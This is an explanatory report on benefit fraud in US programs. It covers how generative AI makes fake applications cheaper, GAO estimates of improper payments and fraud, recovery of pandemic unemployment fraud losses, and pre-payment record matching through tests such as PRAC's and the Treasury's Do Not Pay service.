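# Benefit fraud with generative AI: detecting fake applications and checking before payment

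## How benefit fraud works and what generative AI changes

Benefit fraud is deceiving a public program, such as unemployment insurance, student aid, health coverage or welfare, to get money or services. Examples include a claimant who hides a job, an organized group that files thousands of claims under stolen names, and a clinic that bills for care nobody received. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It makes benefit fraud easier because agencies decide many claims based on what applicants write, upload and say, all of which is now easy to fabricate. Entries in official records are much harder to fake, so an agency's exposure to this fraud depends heavily on whether it checks those records before it pays.

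### The life of a claim

In the United States, for example, the states run unemployment insurance under federal oversight. A worker who loses a job applies online, giving a name, a Social Security number, a last employer and a bank account. A fraudulent applicant may use someone else's name, or use their own and invent the job. The state can stop either kind of fraud by comparing the answers with records it holds or can obtain. Some programs have instead taken the applicant's word, a practice known as self-certification. Self-certification is not a sufficient control against fraud on its own, according to *Combating Fraud* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

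If records leave a gap, the agency then asks for documents such as a pay stub, an identity card or a doctor's letter. Fraudsters can submit forgeries at this stage. The agency can check a document for signs of tampering or ask the supposed issuer whether it is genuine.

A caseworker or a computer system then decides, usually under time pressure. Isaacs and Whittaker (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, point out that federal rules prioritize paying unemployment benefits promptly. They add that states must also certify each claimant's eligibility every week, which no other income support program requires. An unemployment claim therefore involves a series of weekly decisions, and it can start out honest and later become false, for example if the claimant finds work in the sixth week and keeps certifying.

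Payment is the last point at which the agency can stop a false claim without having to recover money. The US Treasury can do a final check of death, prison and debt records and of the bank account. Agencies and states do not always have to use this service, according to GAO's July 2026 report *Combating Fraud* (not Bagdoyan's testimony of the same title). Outsiders can also steal benefits at this stage without applying, by redirecting a genuine claimant's money.

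Review and recovery follow payment. An auditor samples old cases, or a late data match reveals a conflict, and the agency demands repayment or refers the case to investigators. Few cases are investigated. An official in one inspector general's office (the internal watchdog at each large federal agency) told GAO that the office could investigate only the "worst of the worst". It is also hard to find out how much money agencies recover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments*, auditors have found that agencies do not always run recovery audits when they should, and the main government website on the subject has limited information on overpayments.

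### Fraud, error and the $186 billion

Identity fraud means claiming a benefit as someone else, or as a person who does not exist. Bagdoyan described two foreign nationals who used fake Social Security numbers to claim unemployment benefits. They and their accomplices collected about $32,250 in total. Eligibility fraud means claiming under one's own name while lying about income, work, health or some other condition of the benefit. In one GAO example, a person received disaster aid for a hurricane-damaged vacation home by claiming it was their main residence, and had to repay $142,414.

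In provider fraud, a business bills a benefit program for services it did not deliver. A billing manager and the operator of two behavioral health companies collected over $3.6 million this way from Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. They forged signatures and wrote fake patient records, and the operator went to prison for ten years. GAO does not mention AI in any of these cases.

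Improper payments include more than fraud. The term covers any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. For example, if a state miscalculates a weekly benefit and sends a claimant $20 too little, the payment is improper even though nobody lied. US agencies must also count payments they cannot judge because the paperwork is missing.

Federal agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programs in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026. Of that total, $153.1 billion was overpayments, $10.0 billion was underpayments, and $14.3 billion was payments that agencies could not classify. The other $8.4 billion went to the right people in the right amounts but broke some rule. The total rose by about $24 billion in a year, but this is not by itself evidence of a new kind of fraud, because GAO traces the rise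 largely to programs that had reported no estimate the year before. One of these, a grant program for venues closed by the pandemic, added $10.1 billion when it reported for the first time.

The $186 billion figure does not show how much of the money was lost to fraud. GAO's 2023 report *Improper Payments and Fraud* explains that agency officials decide whether a payment was improper, but only a court or a similar process can decide that it was fraudulent. The report adds that the estimating process is not designed to detect or measure fraud. An auditor who samples case files and finds the right documents in each will pass a well-forged claim along with the honest ones.

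Fraud can exceed the reported improper-payment total. GAO separately estimates fraud losses across the whole government at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, based on data for fiscal 2018 to 2022, and Bagdoyan repeated that estimate in April. Agencies reported an average of about $212 billion a year in improper payments over the same five years. Every fraudulent payment is by definition improper, so if GAO's range is anywhere near right, the agencies' estimates missed a lot. The total also leaves out programs that report no estimate, such as Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main federal cash welfare grant, which spent about $16.5 billion in fiscal 2025. GAO's range is very wide and includes the unusual pandemic years, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

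### What generative AI makes cheaper

Stolen identities were already cheap before generative AI. One can cost less than a fast-food meal, a former inspector general told Congress, according to Fox News' *White House anti-fraud task force flags $6.3 billion in potential government fraud*. Building a claim around the identity was harder. Fraudsters had to write a consistent job history, produce matching documents, and supply a face or a voice if the agency asked for one. They also had to vary the wording from claim to claim, because copied text has long helped investigators detect fraud. A language model can write fifty different accounts of the same invented hardship with little more effort than one.

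In June 2026, Anderson (2026), in *Written Testimony*, warned a House committee about AI-generated identity documents, faked audio and video, chatbots used to divert direct deposits, and synthetic identities (invented people assembled from real and made-up details). Anderson spoke for the inspector general's office at the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quoted Chad Bungard, the office's chief strategy officer, as saying in September that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud". Bagdoyan reported one agency official's view that organized groups may use AI and bots to file claims seconds or minutes apart, and added that such tools can let one person operate at a level close to that of an organized group.

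These warnings come from people well placed to see the problem, but they provide little evidence. Anderson listed examples without citing cases, and the official whom Bagdoyan cited said "may". The most specific numbers come from Socure, a company that sells identity checks. It says one ring used generative AI to make 24,148 synthetic identities and sent 35,894 applications to government and commercial targets in about 30 days, or roughly 1,200 a day, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification* (2026). These figures are a vendor's claims rather than a court's findings, they combine benefit agencies with private businesses, and they don't show how many applications were paid.

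Neither Bagdoyan nor Anderson put a dollar figure on benefit fraud committed with AI. A figure from elsewhere is credible only if an agency has published it and explained how it was counted. Neither the $186 billion nor GAO's fraud range is a sound basis for estimating AI's share. That share would be hard to count because payment data show that money went to a false claimant but seldom show what software produced the pay stub.

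Generative AI can imitate documents, but it has no access to the official records behind them. A generated pay stub does not put a matching wage report in the state's files, and a generated diploma does not add a name to a school's list of graduates. In *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon*, Maimon (2026) urged Congress to stop relying solely on documents or face matching and to put more weight on authoritative data and the history of an identity, which criminals cannot easily fabricate. Maimon is a criminologist at Georgia State University who also works for SentiLink, which sells identity verification. His employer could benefit from this advice, but the advice also follows from AI's lack of access to those records.

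Checking claims against records has limits, though. When a thief claims in a real person's name, the details match the records because they are that person's details. The agency then has to establish who is applying, as well as whether the details are true. Some facts have no record to check. GAO gives the example of a benefit that depends on a medical condition, where no database can confirm that the claimant's medical evidence is complete. Provider fraud is also hard to check, because the provider often wrote the main record of whether a service took place.

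### Five kinds of check

Data matching compares the details of an application with official records to find conflicts. It needs no advanced software and can find many conflicts. GAO compared recipients of a federal health insurance tax credit with Social Security's death records. *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas's testimony from January 2026, reported the preliminary result that more than 58,000 recipients in the 2023 plan year, about 0.4 percent of the total, were dead. About 7,000 of them had died before they were enrolled, according to the records.

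Source verification means asking the body that holds the original record, such as an employer, a bank or a tax office, to confirm a particular fact, so the quality of the applicant's document no longer matters. The drawback is that access can be difficult. Federal officials told GAO that obtaining tax records takes time and resources, and one state agency reported that state and federal law barred it from sharing information with other programs in its own state.

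Identity proofing tests whether the applicant is the person named on the claim, often by comparing the applicant's face with an identity card. It may include a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a photo or generated video, is in front of the camera. Document examination looks for signs of forgery in the paper or file itself. Of the five checks, better forgeries threaten this one most directly.

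Risk scoring uses a statistical model to rank claims by how likely they are to be wrong or fraudulent. Thomas described the signs of organized fraud that analysts look for: a burst of applications in a short time, many claims tied to the same personal details, and claims that make no sense for their place or date. A federal pandemic watchdog has trained a tool on more than 5 million relief applications, and the tool can review 20,000 applications a second and flag anomalies before payment, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026). Staff can use the scores to decide which claims to examine first, but they still have to apply one of the other checks, because a high score does not prove that a claim is false.

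### Paying first or checking first

Agencies can run most of these checks before or after the money goes out. Pay and chase means paying claims first and then trying to recover the money from those that turn out to be false. Pre-payment verification means checking identity, eligibility or evidence before paying. Bagdoyan called pay and chase "costly and ineffective" and said that investigation and prosecution reach only a small fraction of fraud and return "pennies on the dollar". The standard example of pay and chase is the pandemic unemployment programs, where GAO thinks fraud probably exceeded $100 billion.

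Social Security estimated $9.3 billion in overpayments for fiscal 2025, according to Anderson. The inspector general's investigations that year led to 566 convictions and contributed to about $332 million in what the office calls monetary accomplishments. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because the overpayments include honest errors that investigators would never see, and the $332 million includes fines and estimated savings. Even so, the scale of criminal investigation is clearly small compared with the overpayments.

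The same office helps run joint units with the states that investigate doubtful disability claims, generally before payment or as soon as someone suspects fraud. Over fiscal 2024 and 2025, those units' work led to more than 2,600 claims being denied or ended, for which Anderson gives projected savings of $179.6 million in Social Security's own programs. That figure estimates the benefits the agency would otherwise have paid, so it is less certain than a count of money recovered, but the agency doesn't have to recover money it never paid out.

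Agencies that pay before checking do so mostly because people who have lost their income need money quickly and the law requires agencies to act fast. State unemployment managers told GAO that they struggled to meet federal deadlines while also verifying identities. Any check strict enough to stop false claims will also delay some genuine ones. Federal policy has nonetheless moved toward checking first. An executive order of March 2025 directed the Treasury to ensure that all payments it makes for agencies are verified before it certifies them (Global Government Forum, *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*, 2026).

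There seems to be considerable room for earlier checking. For fiscal 2022, agencies attributed $145.1 billion of their $247 billion in improper payments to not checking information they could access, according to GAO. A standard example is an agency that has access to the national death file but does not check it, and pays someone who has died. Another $35.9 billion involved records that existed but that the agency could not access, often because of legal restrictions. Only $24.2 billion involved cases where no usable record existed. The agencies chose these categories themselves, and the amounts include both error and fraud, so they do not show how much fraud earlier checking would have prevented.

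## Pandemic unemployment insurance in the United States: paying first and recovering later

The emergency unemployment programs of 2020 and 2021 are the best-measured case of a government paying benefits before checking claims. GAO estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, and by spring 2023 the states had reported recovering $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments. Generative AI played little part in the fraud. The programs mostly ended in September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, and the criminals relied on stolen names, counterfeit licenses and bribed officials. The biggest loophole was in a program that at first required no evidence, so applicants didn't need to forge any.

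### How the money went out

Congress set up temporary unemployment programs in March 2020, amid historic job losses. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered self-employed people, gig workers and others who did not qualify for regular unemployment insurance. Other programs raised weekly benefits and let people claim for longer. The whole unemployment system spent about $878 billion from April 2020 to September 2022, GAO told Congress in February 2023. About $669 billion of that went through the temporary programs.

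There was a good case for paying quickly. Claimants needed the money urgently, and 30 studies reviewed by GAO showed that expanding unemployment benefits in hard times helped stabilize the economy and had only a limited effect on people's incentive to return to work. Most of the money went to the right people in the right amounts.

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance relied at first on self-certification, so applicants did not have to prove self-employment or past income. In regular unemployment insurance, a state can compare a claim with the wages an employer has reported. Self-employed people have no employer to report their income, so states had fewer records to check their claims against. Congress began requiring documents only at the end of 2020, about nine months after the program started.

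A false claim was also worth a lot. The weekly supplement alone was $600 until the end of July 2020, which came to roughly $10,000 for someone who claimed from the start of April. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG) lists prosecutions involving similar sums. A Philadelphia woman filed at least 90 false claims, and Pennsylvania paid out at least $950,000, a little over $10,000 per claim. A Florida ring filed at least 357 claims with California and took at least $4.8 million, or about $13,400 per claim. Because stolen identities were cheap, thieves could profit even if states rejected most of their claims.

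Many state systems ran on outdated technology, and the OIG reported that many states did not have their internal fraud controls working when the pandemic began. The Labor Department paid for an identity verification service, but states could not use it until July 2020. By October 2022, 41 states were using it. The national association of state officials described unrelenting attacks by foreign organized crime groups.

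Some of the false claims were crude. The Philadelphia woman filed hers from her own address, and a woman in Virginia filed claims in the names of 22 prison inmates. Counting claims per address or checking names against a list of prisoners could have flagged these cases without anyone judging a document. A federal watchdog later tested how many pandemic applications a check of Social Security numbers would have caught.

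Better identity checks would not have stopped all of the fraud, though. The Florida ring used counterfeit driver's licenses to pass an online identity check. In Michigan, a group of state staff and contractors removed fraud warnings from claims in a scheme involving bribes, and more than $2.8 million in false benefits was paid.

### Estimating the fraud

GAO first published a national estimate in December 2022. It took the low end of the Labor Department's estimated fraud rate for the regular program in the year to June 2021 (7.6 percent of payments) and applied it to all pandemic spending, which gave more than $60 billion. GAO treated this figure as a lower limit because the method assumed that fraud was no more common in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the regular program. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was clearly riskier, since applicants certified their own eligibility.

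In September 2023 GAO replaced this figure with a range of $100 billion to $135 billion for April 2020 to May 2023. Its staff reviewed a sample of payments and matched them against other federal databases to look for signs of fraud. They also built an econometric model on data about claims and economic conditions, filled gaps in the data with estimates (imputation), and projected the results to all 53 states and territories that took part. The range allows for sampling error with a 95 percent confidence interval. It equals 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put at about $900 billion.

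The new estimate was roughly double the old one. According to the think tank AEI, a key reason is that GAO now included an estimate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The OIG had separately estimated over $76 billion in February 2023.

The Labor Department told GAO that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and criticized the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The objection has some force because GAO's reviewers had to judge from records whether a payment looked fraudulent, which is a looser standard than a state's formal finding or a conviction. GAO answered that it had used several data sources and validity checks to allow for this uncertainty. The department did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

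The states recovered only a small share of the fraud under either estimate. If GAO's old figure of $60 billion were right, they would have recovered about 2 percent instead of about 1 percent.

### How much came back

A recovery rate is the share of wrongly paid money that an agency gets back. It can look respectable or dismal depending on what counts as wrongly paid. These are the states' figures as of May 1, 2023, for payments and recoveries since March 2020:

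| Base | Amount | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overpayments that states identified | $55.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 12% |
| Overpayments that states identified as fraud | $5.3 billion | $1.2 billion | 23% |
| All fraud, as GAO estimates it | $100–135 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.9–1.2% |

States recovered nearly a quarter of the money they had identified as lost to fraud, but they had identified only 4 to 5 percent of the fraud that GAO estimates took place. Most of the failure was therefore in identifying fraud, before any attempt to collect. The other $50.5 billion of overpayments, which states had not classed as fraudulent, probably includes some fraud. But even if all $55.8 billion of overpayments were fraud, that would be only about 40 to 55 percent of GAO's estimate.

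A state can also report a good recovery rate while leaving out almost all of its losses, because the rate covers only the losses it has identified. AEI cites California, which reported $11 billion in confirmed fraud losses in 2021 and attributed 95 percent of its confirmed fraudulent payments to Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. A later Labor Department letter listed only $43 million in overpayments that the state had identified in that program. Colorado, with a sixth of California's labor force, had identified 55 times as much.

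More recent figures are partial. In March 2025, Rep. Ron Estes's office put recoveries at $5 billion in *House Passes Unemployment Fraud Legislation*. This figure matches neither of the totals states reported in 2023, so it is a weak basis for judging progress.

Maryland has the clearest new recoveries. In August 2025 the Department of Labor (2025) announced the return of about $520 million in suspected fraudulent payments, and by June 2026 a second recovery had brought the state's total to more than $1 billion, according to the Department of Labor. Together, that $1 billion and the $1.2 billion from 2023 equal about 2 percent of the fraud GAO estimated. This sum is rough because it omits whatever other states have recovered since 2023. It also overstates how much was recovered by pursuing payments after they were made, because a bank had already frozen the first $520 million.

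There may be more money of this kind. The OIG examined 6.5 million prepaid benefit cards at two financial institutions and found about $912 million that may have come from fraud. About $720 million was still on the cards, and the rest had passed to the state offices that hold unclaimed property. The OIG still has to analyze two more institutions. If all $912 million were recovered and none of it overlapped with Maryland's money, total recoveries would reach about $3.1 billion, or 2 to 3 percent of the estimated fraud.

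### Why recovery is slow

A state first has to discover that a payment was false. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that states may not identify fraud immediately because they must offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they deny, and law enforcement may have to investigate before anyone can establish fraud. By June 2022, more than two years into the pandemic, states had formally established only $4.3 billion of fraud.

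The state must then identify who owes the money. If a claimant lied about having a job, the person named on the claim owes it, but in identity fraud the claim names the victim, who owes nothing. States usually collect by asking for repayment or by offset, which means deducting the debt from other money due to the same person. In identity fraud, neither method works until investigators find out who collected the benefits.

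By the time the authorities try to recover a fraudulent payment, the money has often gone. One Nigerian man and his accomplices bought stolen personal details online, opened US bank and card accounts to receive the benefits, recruited American account holders to pass the money on, and converted it to Bitcoin. They sought about $10 million between March and July 2020 and received more than $1.5 million. The court ordered him to pay more than $1.6 million in restitution but to forfeit only about $415,000. In another case, a woman in the United Kingdom hid her location and filed nearly 200 claims with Maryland, which lost more than $1.7 million. Many other groups withdrew the money as cash from ATMs.

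States may also waive overpayments that did not involve fraud, which makes sense when a state's own mistake left an unemployed person owing thousands of dollars. Labor Department rules do not allow them to waive fraudulent overpayments. However, the Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), an audit published in September 2025, covers millions of dollars in improperly waived overpayments, some of them fraudulent. Until a state establishes fraud, it can easily mistake a fraudulent overpayment for an honest one.

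Other debtors cannot pay, and states can write off their debts as uncollectible. Court-ordered restitution can also go unpaid. A former contractor in the Michigan scheme took at least $34,000, and the court sentenced her to three years of probation and ordered her to pay more than $1.6 million in restitution. She is unlikely to be able to pay that much. Totals that count restitution when a judge orders it therefore overstate how much money has been recovered.

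States cause some of the delay themselves. Maryland had the largest recent recovery from a bank, but an audit by the Maryland Department of Legislative Services covering November 2020 to January 2025 found that the state did not pursue $807.4 million in overpayments in time. Up to $760.7 million of that, or 94 percent, is no longer collectible.

States also have weak incentives to recover this money. They do much of the work, but the temporary programs spent federal money, and Maryland's latest recovery went back to the US Treasury. The OIG has urged Congress to consider a proposal that would let states keep up to 5 percent of the fraudulent overpayments they recover and spend it on program integrity. The Labor Department allocated about $1.4 billion in grants to states for work that included fighting fraud, but in June 2023 Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars of such aid as part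 of a debt-ceiling deal, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

### The investigators' backlog

Before the pandemic, the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General opened about 100 investigative matters on unemployment insurance in an average year. From the start of the pandemic to May 2025, it opened more than 210,000, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. About 158,000 were still open as complaints that the office lacked the resources to review.

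Over the same period, its investigations led to charges against more than 2,000 people and to more than 1,500 convictions. About one person was charged for every hundred matters opened, though this ratio is rough because a single scheme can draw several complaints and involve many people. The convictions brought more than 39,000 months of prison time, an average of about 26 months per conviction.

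The office had 89 field agents handling about 1,375 matters, or 15 each. It considers five to ten per agent the right number. Contractors used to sort incoming complaints, keeping those that might meet the threshold for federal prosecution and sending the rest to the states, but the office ended their contract in 2023 to save money. For fiscal 2026, the inspector general asked for $120 million. The president's budget requested $91.4 million, $6 million less than the year before, with 290 staff instead of 301.

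The total cost of all this is hard to estimate. The OIG's regular budgets for fiscal 2021 to 2025 total about $474 million, but that includes audits and investigations of other programs. It excludes emergency pandemic funding and the cost of the FBI, other agencies, prosecutors, courts and prisons. The office reports $1.1 billion in monetary results from its unemployment investigations up to May 2025, which includes court-ordered restitution, seized money and money returned by banks. The OIG also says that each dollar spent on it has returned nearly $85 over ten years, but that figure is mostly irrelevant to recovery because it counts costs that auditors questioned and money they thought agencies could use better.

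Cases also take years. The Nigerian man's scheme ended in July 2020, and a judge sentenced him in October 2025. The Philadelphia woman filed her claims between May and October 2020 and was sentenced in February 2026. The Florida ring stopped in August 2022, and its members went to prison a little over three years later. The slowest case involved an Illinois woman who took part in an unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. While under indictment for it, she claimed pandemic unemployment benefits she was not entitled to and filed false applications for pandemic business loans. The court sentenced her in October 2025.

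These delays matter because prosecutors usually have five years from the offense to bring charges of mail or wire fraud, or ten if the fraud affected a financial institution. The temporary programs ran from March 2020 to September 2021, so the five-year limit began to expire for the earliest cases in spring 2025 and, without a change in the law, would have expired for most of the rest by September 2026. The OIG had already lost the chance to pursue some early cases by the time of its 2026 budget request.

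The House of Representatives has twice voted to allow more time to bring cases. In March 2025, sixteen days before the first cases were due to expire, it passed a bill to extend the time limit from five years to ten, as the House Ways and Means Committee announced in *House Passes Overwhelmingly Bipartisan Legislation to Empower Law Enforcement* (2025). The vote was 295 to 127. The bill reached the Senate two days later and had gone no further by June 2026, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Enforcement Act* (2025).

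On June 29, 2026, the House passed a second bill, H.R. 8873, which had cleared committee by 41 votes to 0, according to Rep. Beth Van Duyne's office (2026). It would extend the time limit for the remaining cases and create a task force to help states recover stolen money, according to Rep. Tom Suozzi's office in *House Passes Suozzi-Led Bipartisan Bill to Recover Stolen COVID-Era Unemployment Funds* (2026). The Senate then had about two months to act before five years had passed since the end of the temporary programs' main period. Congress had already extended the limit for fraud in the pandemic's small-business loan programs in 2022. An extension alone would not clear the backlog, and the OIG has asked for more resources as well as more time.

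### The June 2026 demand to the states

On June 17, 2026, the Labor Department wrote to governors in 53 states and territories about fraud in their unemployment programs, according to Purifoy (2026) in *Punching In*. Sonderling (2026), the acting labor secretary, threatened to withhold the federal money for running the programs, "for the first time in modern history".

Sonderling named California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, which together made more than $2.4 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025. New York accounted for about $751 million, with an improper payment rate of nearly 23 percent, and California for more than $576 million. These figures include honest mistakes and were recorded years after the emergency programs closed, so they do not measure how much pandemic-style fraud continues. Sonderling also blamed the Biden administration for the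 fraud, although the emergency programs began under the first Trump administration.

In California's reply, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom criticized the first Trump administration's "lax regulations and rushed distribution" of benefits and said that California "outperforms other states in addressing fraud" (ABC News, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, 2026). The criticism is fair up to a point, since the federal rules did allow self-certification. The claim that California outperforms other states is harder to accept. A week before the Labor Department's letter, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees labor policy, had reminded Newsom that California's own state auditor called the state's work on unemployment fraud "inadequate". California has also halted genuine claims along with false ones.

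At first, it was unclear what the states had to do. Several told the news outlet NOTUS that they knew little about the new directive, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The American Bazaar reported Sonderling as saying that the letters required states to verify claimants before paying them, in place of a "pay first, verify later" approach. The letter contains no such requirement and says that specific directives will follow.

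The threat could also work against its purpose, because a state that lost its administrative grants would have less money for the staff and systems that check claims. At the same time, the Department of Labor was requesting $2.8 billion for state administration and an extra $25 million for identity verification in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to FedScoop. States also face pressure to pay faster. When the department announced a review of California's program in February 2026, it complained of late payments as well as a rising rate of improper ones.

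Starting November 16, 2026, a new rule gives federal officials easier access to the states' unemployment data, according to PolicyRisk's *DOL Monitors State Unemployment Benefit Recoveries*. The OIG had sought this access because a claim that looks ordinary in one state can stand out when an investigator sees the same Social Security number in several. It still wants Congress to make the access permanent, since a later administration could reverse the rule.

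## Matching applicants against official records: the pandemic data test and Do Not Pay

In June 2025 a federal watchdog reported that three pandemic relief programs had paid an estimated $79 billion on applications with names, birth dates or Social Security numbers that did not match official records. A basic identity check would have found these mismatches. Only $9.8 billion of the total was unemployment benefits. The Treasury has since started checking its payments against death records and has flagged very few. Matching is cheap and can stop some false claims before they are paid, but it does little against a thief who has a living person's full details.

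### The Social Security number test

Congress set up the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of federal inspectors general, in March 2020 to oversee relief spending. The test in PRAC's *Fraud Prevention Alert* covered pandemic unemployment insurance and two small-business programs, the Paycheck Protection Program and COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. Analysts randomly drew 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million applications that had received money. They sent the Social Security number, name and, where available, birth date from each record to the Social Security Administration.

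Social Security checked whether it had ever issued the number, whether the name and birth date agreed with its files, and whether the number's owner had died. It returned the answers in less than a week. Nearly 24,000 records had questionable details:

| Program | Records tested | Questionable | Share | Projected payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paycheck Protection Program | 256,000 | 13,527 | 5.3% | $13.8 billion |
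| Economic Injury Disaster Loans | 256,000 | 7,893 | 3.1% | $55.8 billion |
| Pandemic unemployment insurance | 150,000 | 2,434 | 1.6% | $9.8 billion |
| All three | 662,000 | 23,854 | 3.6% | $79 billion |

To estimate the dollar figures from the sample, the analysts first split each loan among its applicants, so a $10,000 loan to a business with five owners became five records of $2,000. They then used bootstrapping, drawing records at random from the tested sample and putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had a simulated population as large as the real one. They added up the payments tied to questionable numbers and repeated the process many times. The totals fell between $79.41 billion and $79.54 billion, and the count of questionable numbers fell between 1.4 million and 1.5 million.

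That dollar range is almost certainly too narrow. Bootstrap samples are normally the same size as the original sample, because that size limits the precision of the estimate. Drawing tens of millions of records from a sample of 662,000 makes the result look more certain than it is. But even a wider range wouldn't account for the larger uncertainty about how many of the mismatches were fraud.

### Why a mismatch is not proof of fraud

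About 79 percent of the questionable records had a name that did not match Social Security's files. Names are also where honest applicants are likely to fail a computer match, because of a nickname, a misspelling or a clerical error. PRAC found records that failed only because someone had entered the first and last names in the wrong order. Social Security keeps its matching rules secret, including how it treats maiden names and hyphens, so the analysts could not estimate the share of false positives.

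Another 2,783 records had the wrong birth date, and 2,130 had a number that Social Security had never issued. An unissued number is stronger evidence of fraud, but a genuine applicant can produce one by mistyping a digit. PRAC's claim that checking applicants first "could have prevented" over $79 billion in potential fraud is therefore too strong, because it would be true only if every mismatch was fraudulent and every agency would have refused to pay. The test does support PRAC's more modest conclusion that an agency could have concentrated its staff on about 4 percent of the records.

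The test also missed some suspect records. The Paycheck Protection Program did not require a birth date, and 87 percent of its sampled records had none. About 95 percent of the records without a birth date passed, compared with 93 percent of those with one. A further 11,514 records across the three programs matched completely but belonged to people who had died. PRAC left these records out because it did not know whether the people had died before or after applying. Social Security told PRAC that the law did not allow it to share the dates of death.

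For unemployment insurance, the projected $9.8 billion is only 7 to 10 percent of the $100 billion to $135 billion that GAO estimates fraudsters took. The comparison is rough, because GAO's estimate covers a longer period and PRAC tested only claims that states had paid, not any they had already rejected over a bad number. Even so, a Social Security match would probably have missed most of the fraudulent claims, which presumably used real people's correct details or came from claimants who lied under their own names. The match also added few new leads, because the Labor Department's inspector general had already identified 95 percent of the questionable numbers in the unemployment sample.

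### How Do Not Pay works

Do Not Pay is a free Treasury service that lets agencies search many sets of records in one place. It grew out of a 2010 memorandum by President Obama, and federal law now requires agencies to check their payments through it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). States may also use it for federally funded programs they run, such as unemployment insurance and Medicaid.

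The law names six sets of records, covering people who have died, people in prison, contractors barred from federal work, people who owe the government money, people behind on federal loans, and health providers excluded from federal programs. Do Not Pay also provides other sources, including a sanctions list, death notices from newspapers and funeral homes, and a link to banks that can confirm whether an account belongs to the intended payee.

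However, Do Not Pay lacks some of the records named in the law. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed federal prison records as available through Do Not Pay, but not Social Security's file on state and local prisoners. A search would therefore have missed a claim in the name of someone in a county jail.

An agency can search at several points during a claim. A caseworker can look up one applicant and see any match immediately, or the agency can send a file of upcoming payments and get results the next day. For people it pays regularly, the agency can ask for continuous monitoring, which alerts it when, for example, a pensioner appears in the death records. It can also connect its system to the service so that the search is part of processing each application.

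The Treasury passes a match to the paying agency without stopping the payment, and the agency has to decide whether the match is correct and whether it matters. An official at the agency certifies each payment and is legally responsible for it. Before cutting or refusing someone's benefit because of a match, the agency must confirm the finding independently, notify the person and usually allow 30 days for a response. Some programs keep paying in the meantime.

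This caution is justified because a match can be correct but irrelevant, or it can be wrong. A contractor barred from federal work, for example, can still collect a Social Security pension. The Defense Department found that most of its matches were false positives, for instance when a vendor's taxpayer number happened to be the same as a dead person's Social Security number. Both numbers have nine digits, and the service does not distinguish between them.

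Agencies disagree about how useful Do Not Pay is. For fiscal 2024, 48 of the 62 agencies that reported to a government website said they used it, and 15 of those 48 said it did not help them prevent improper payments. But the agency that runs Medicare reported that the service had helped it prevent $2.6 billion in payments that year. Failing to search the records can also be expensive. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had skipped some of the required records and paid more than $145 million in loans and grants to recipients listed in them.

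### Executive Order 14249

For years, few federal programs had full access to Do Not Pay's databases. *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026), delivered to a House subcommittee on the Treasury's behalf, reports that only 4 percent of programs had completed the legal steps to use every database in fiscal 2024. The White House budget office said in August 2025 that the service had so far "failed as a tool for comprehensive screening".

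President Trump had signed Executive Order 14249 five months earlier to change this. *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury to set up checks on the payments it makes for agencies before officials certify them. The Treasury is to consider requiring that each payee is alive and has a proper identification number, and that the bank account is open and belongs to the payee. It is also to consider returning payments that fail these checks to the agency. Agencies can ask for exemptions.

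By the end of fiscal 2026, the share of programs with access had risen to 99 percent, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), a Treasury announcement carried by Newsroom America. That figure counts programs that can search the records, and some may rarely do so. The Treasury screened 2.3 billion records during the year, nearly four times as many as the year before, which is a better sign of actual use.

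The order has less effect on unemployment insurance than its title suggests, because the new screening covers payments that the Treasury makes itself, and states pay unemployment benefits. A false unemployment claim is checked against these records only if the state runs its own search. States have been able to do so since July 2024 through a data hub for unemployment agencies. By March 2025 the number of death matches they obtained through the hub had risen sevenfold, according to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), but the Labor Department had not estimated how much money this saved.

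### What the results count

The largest published figure for Do Not Pay is also the hardest to interpret, because it combines different kinds of results. On the home page of its *Do Not Pay* site, the Treasury claims that it and the service helped agencies prevent, detect or recover $11.7 billion in potential fraud and other improper payments in fiscal 2025. Another page, *About Do Not Pay*, gives the same total but omits the word "potential". Neither page shows how much of the total was never paid out, how much was only identified as doubtful, and how much was recovered after payment.

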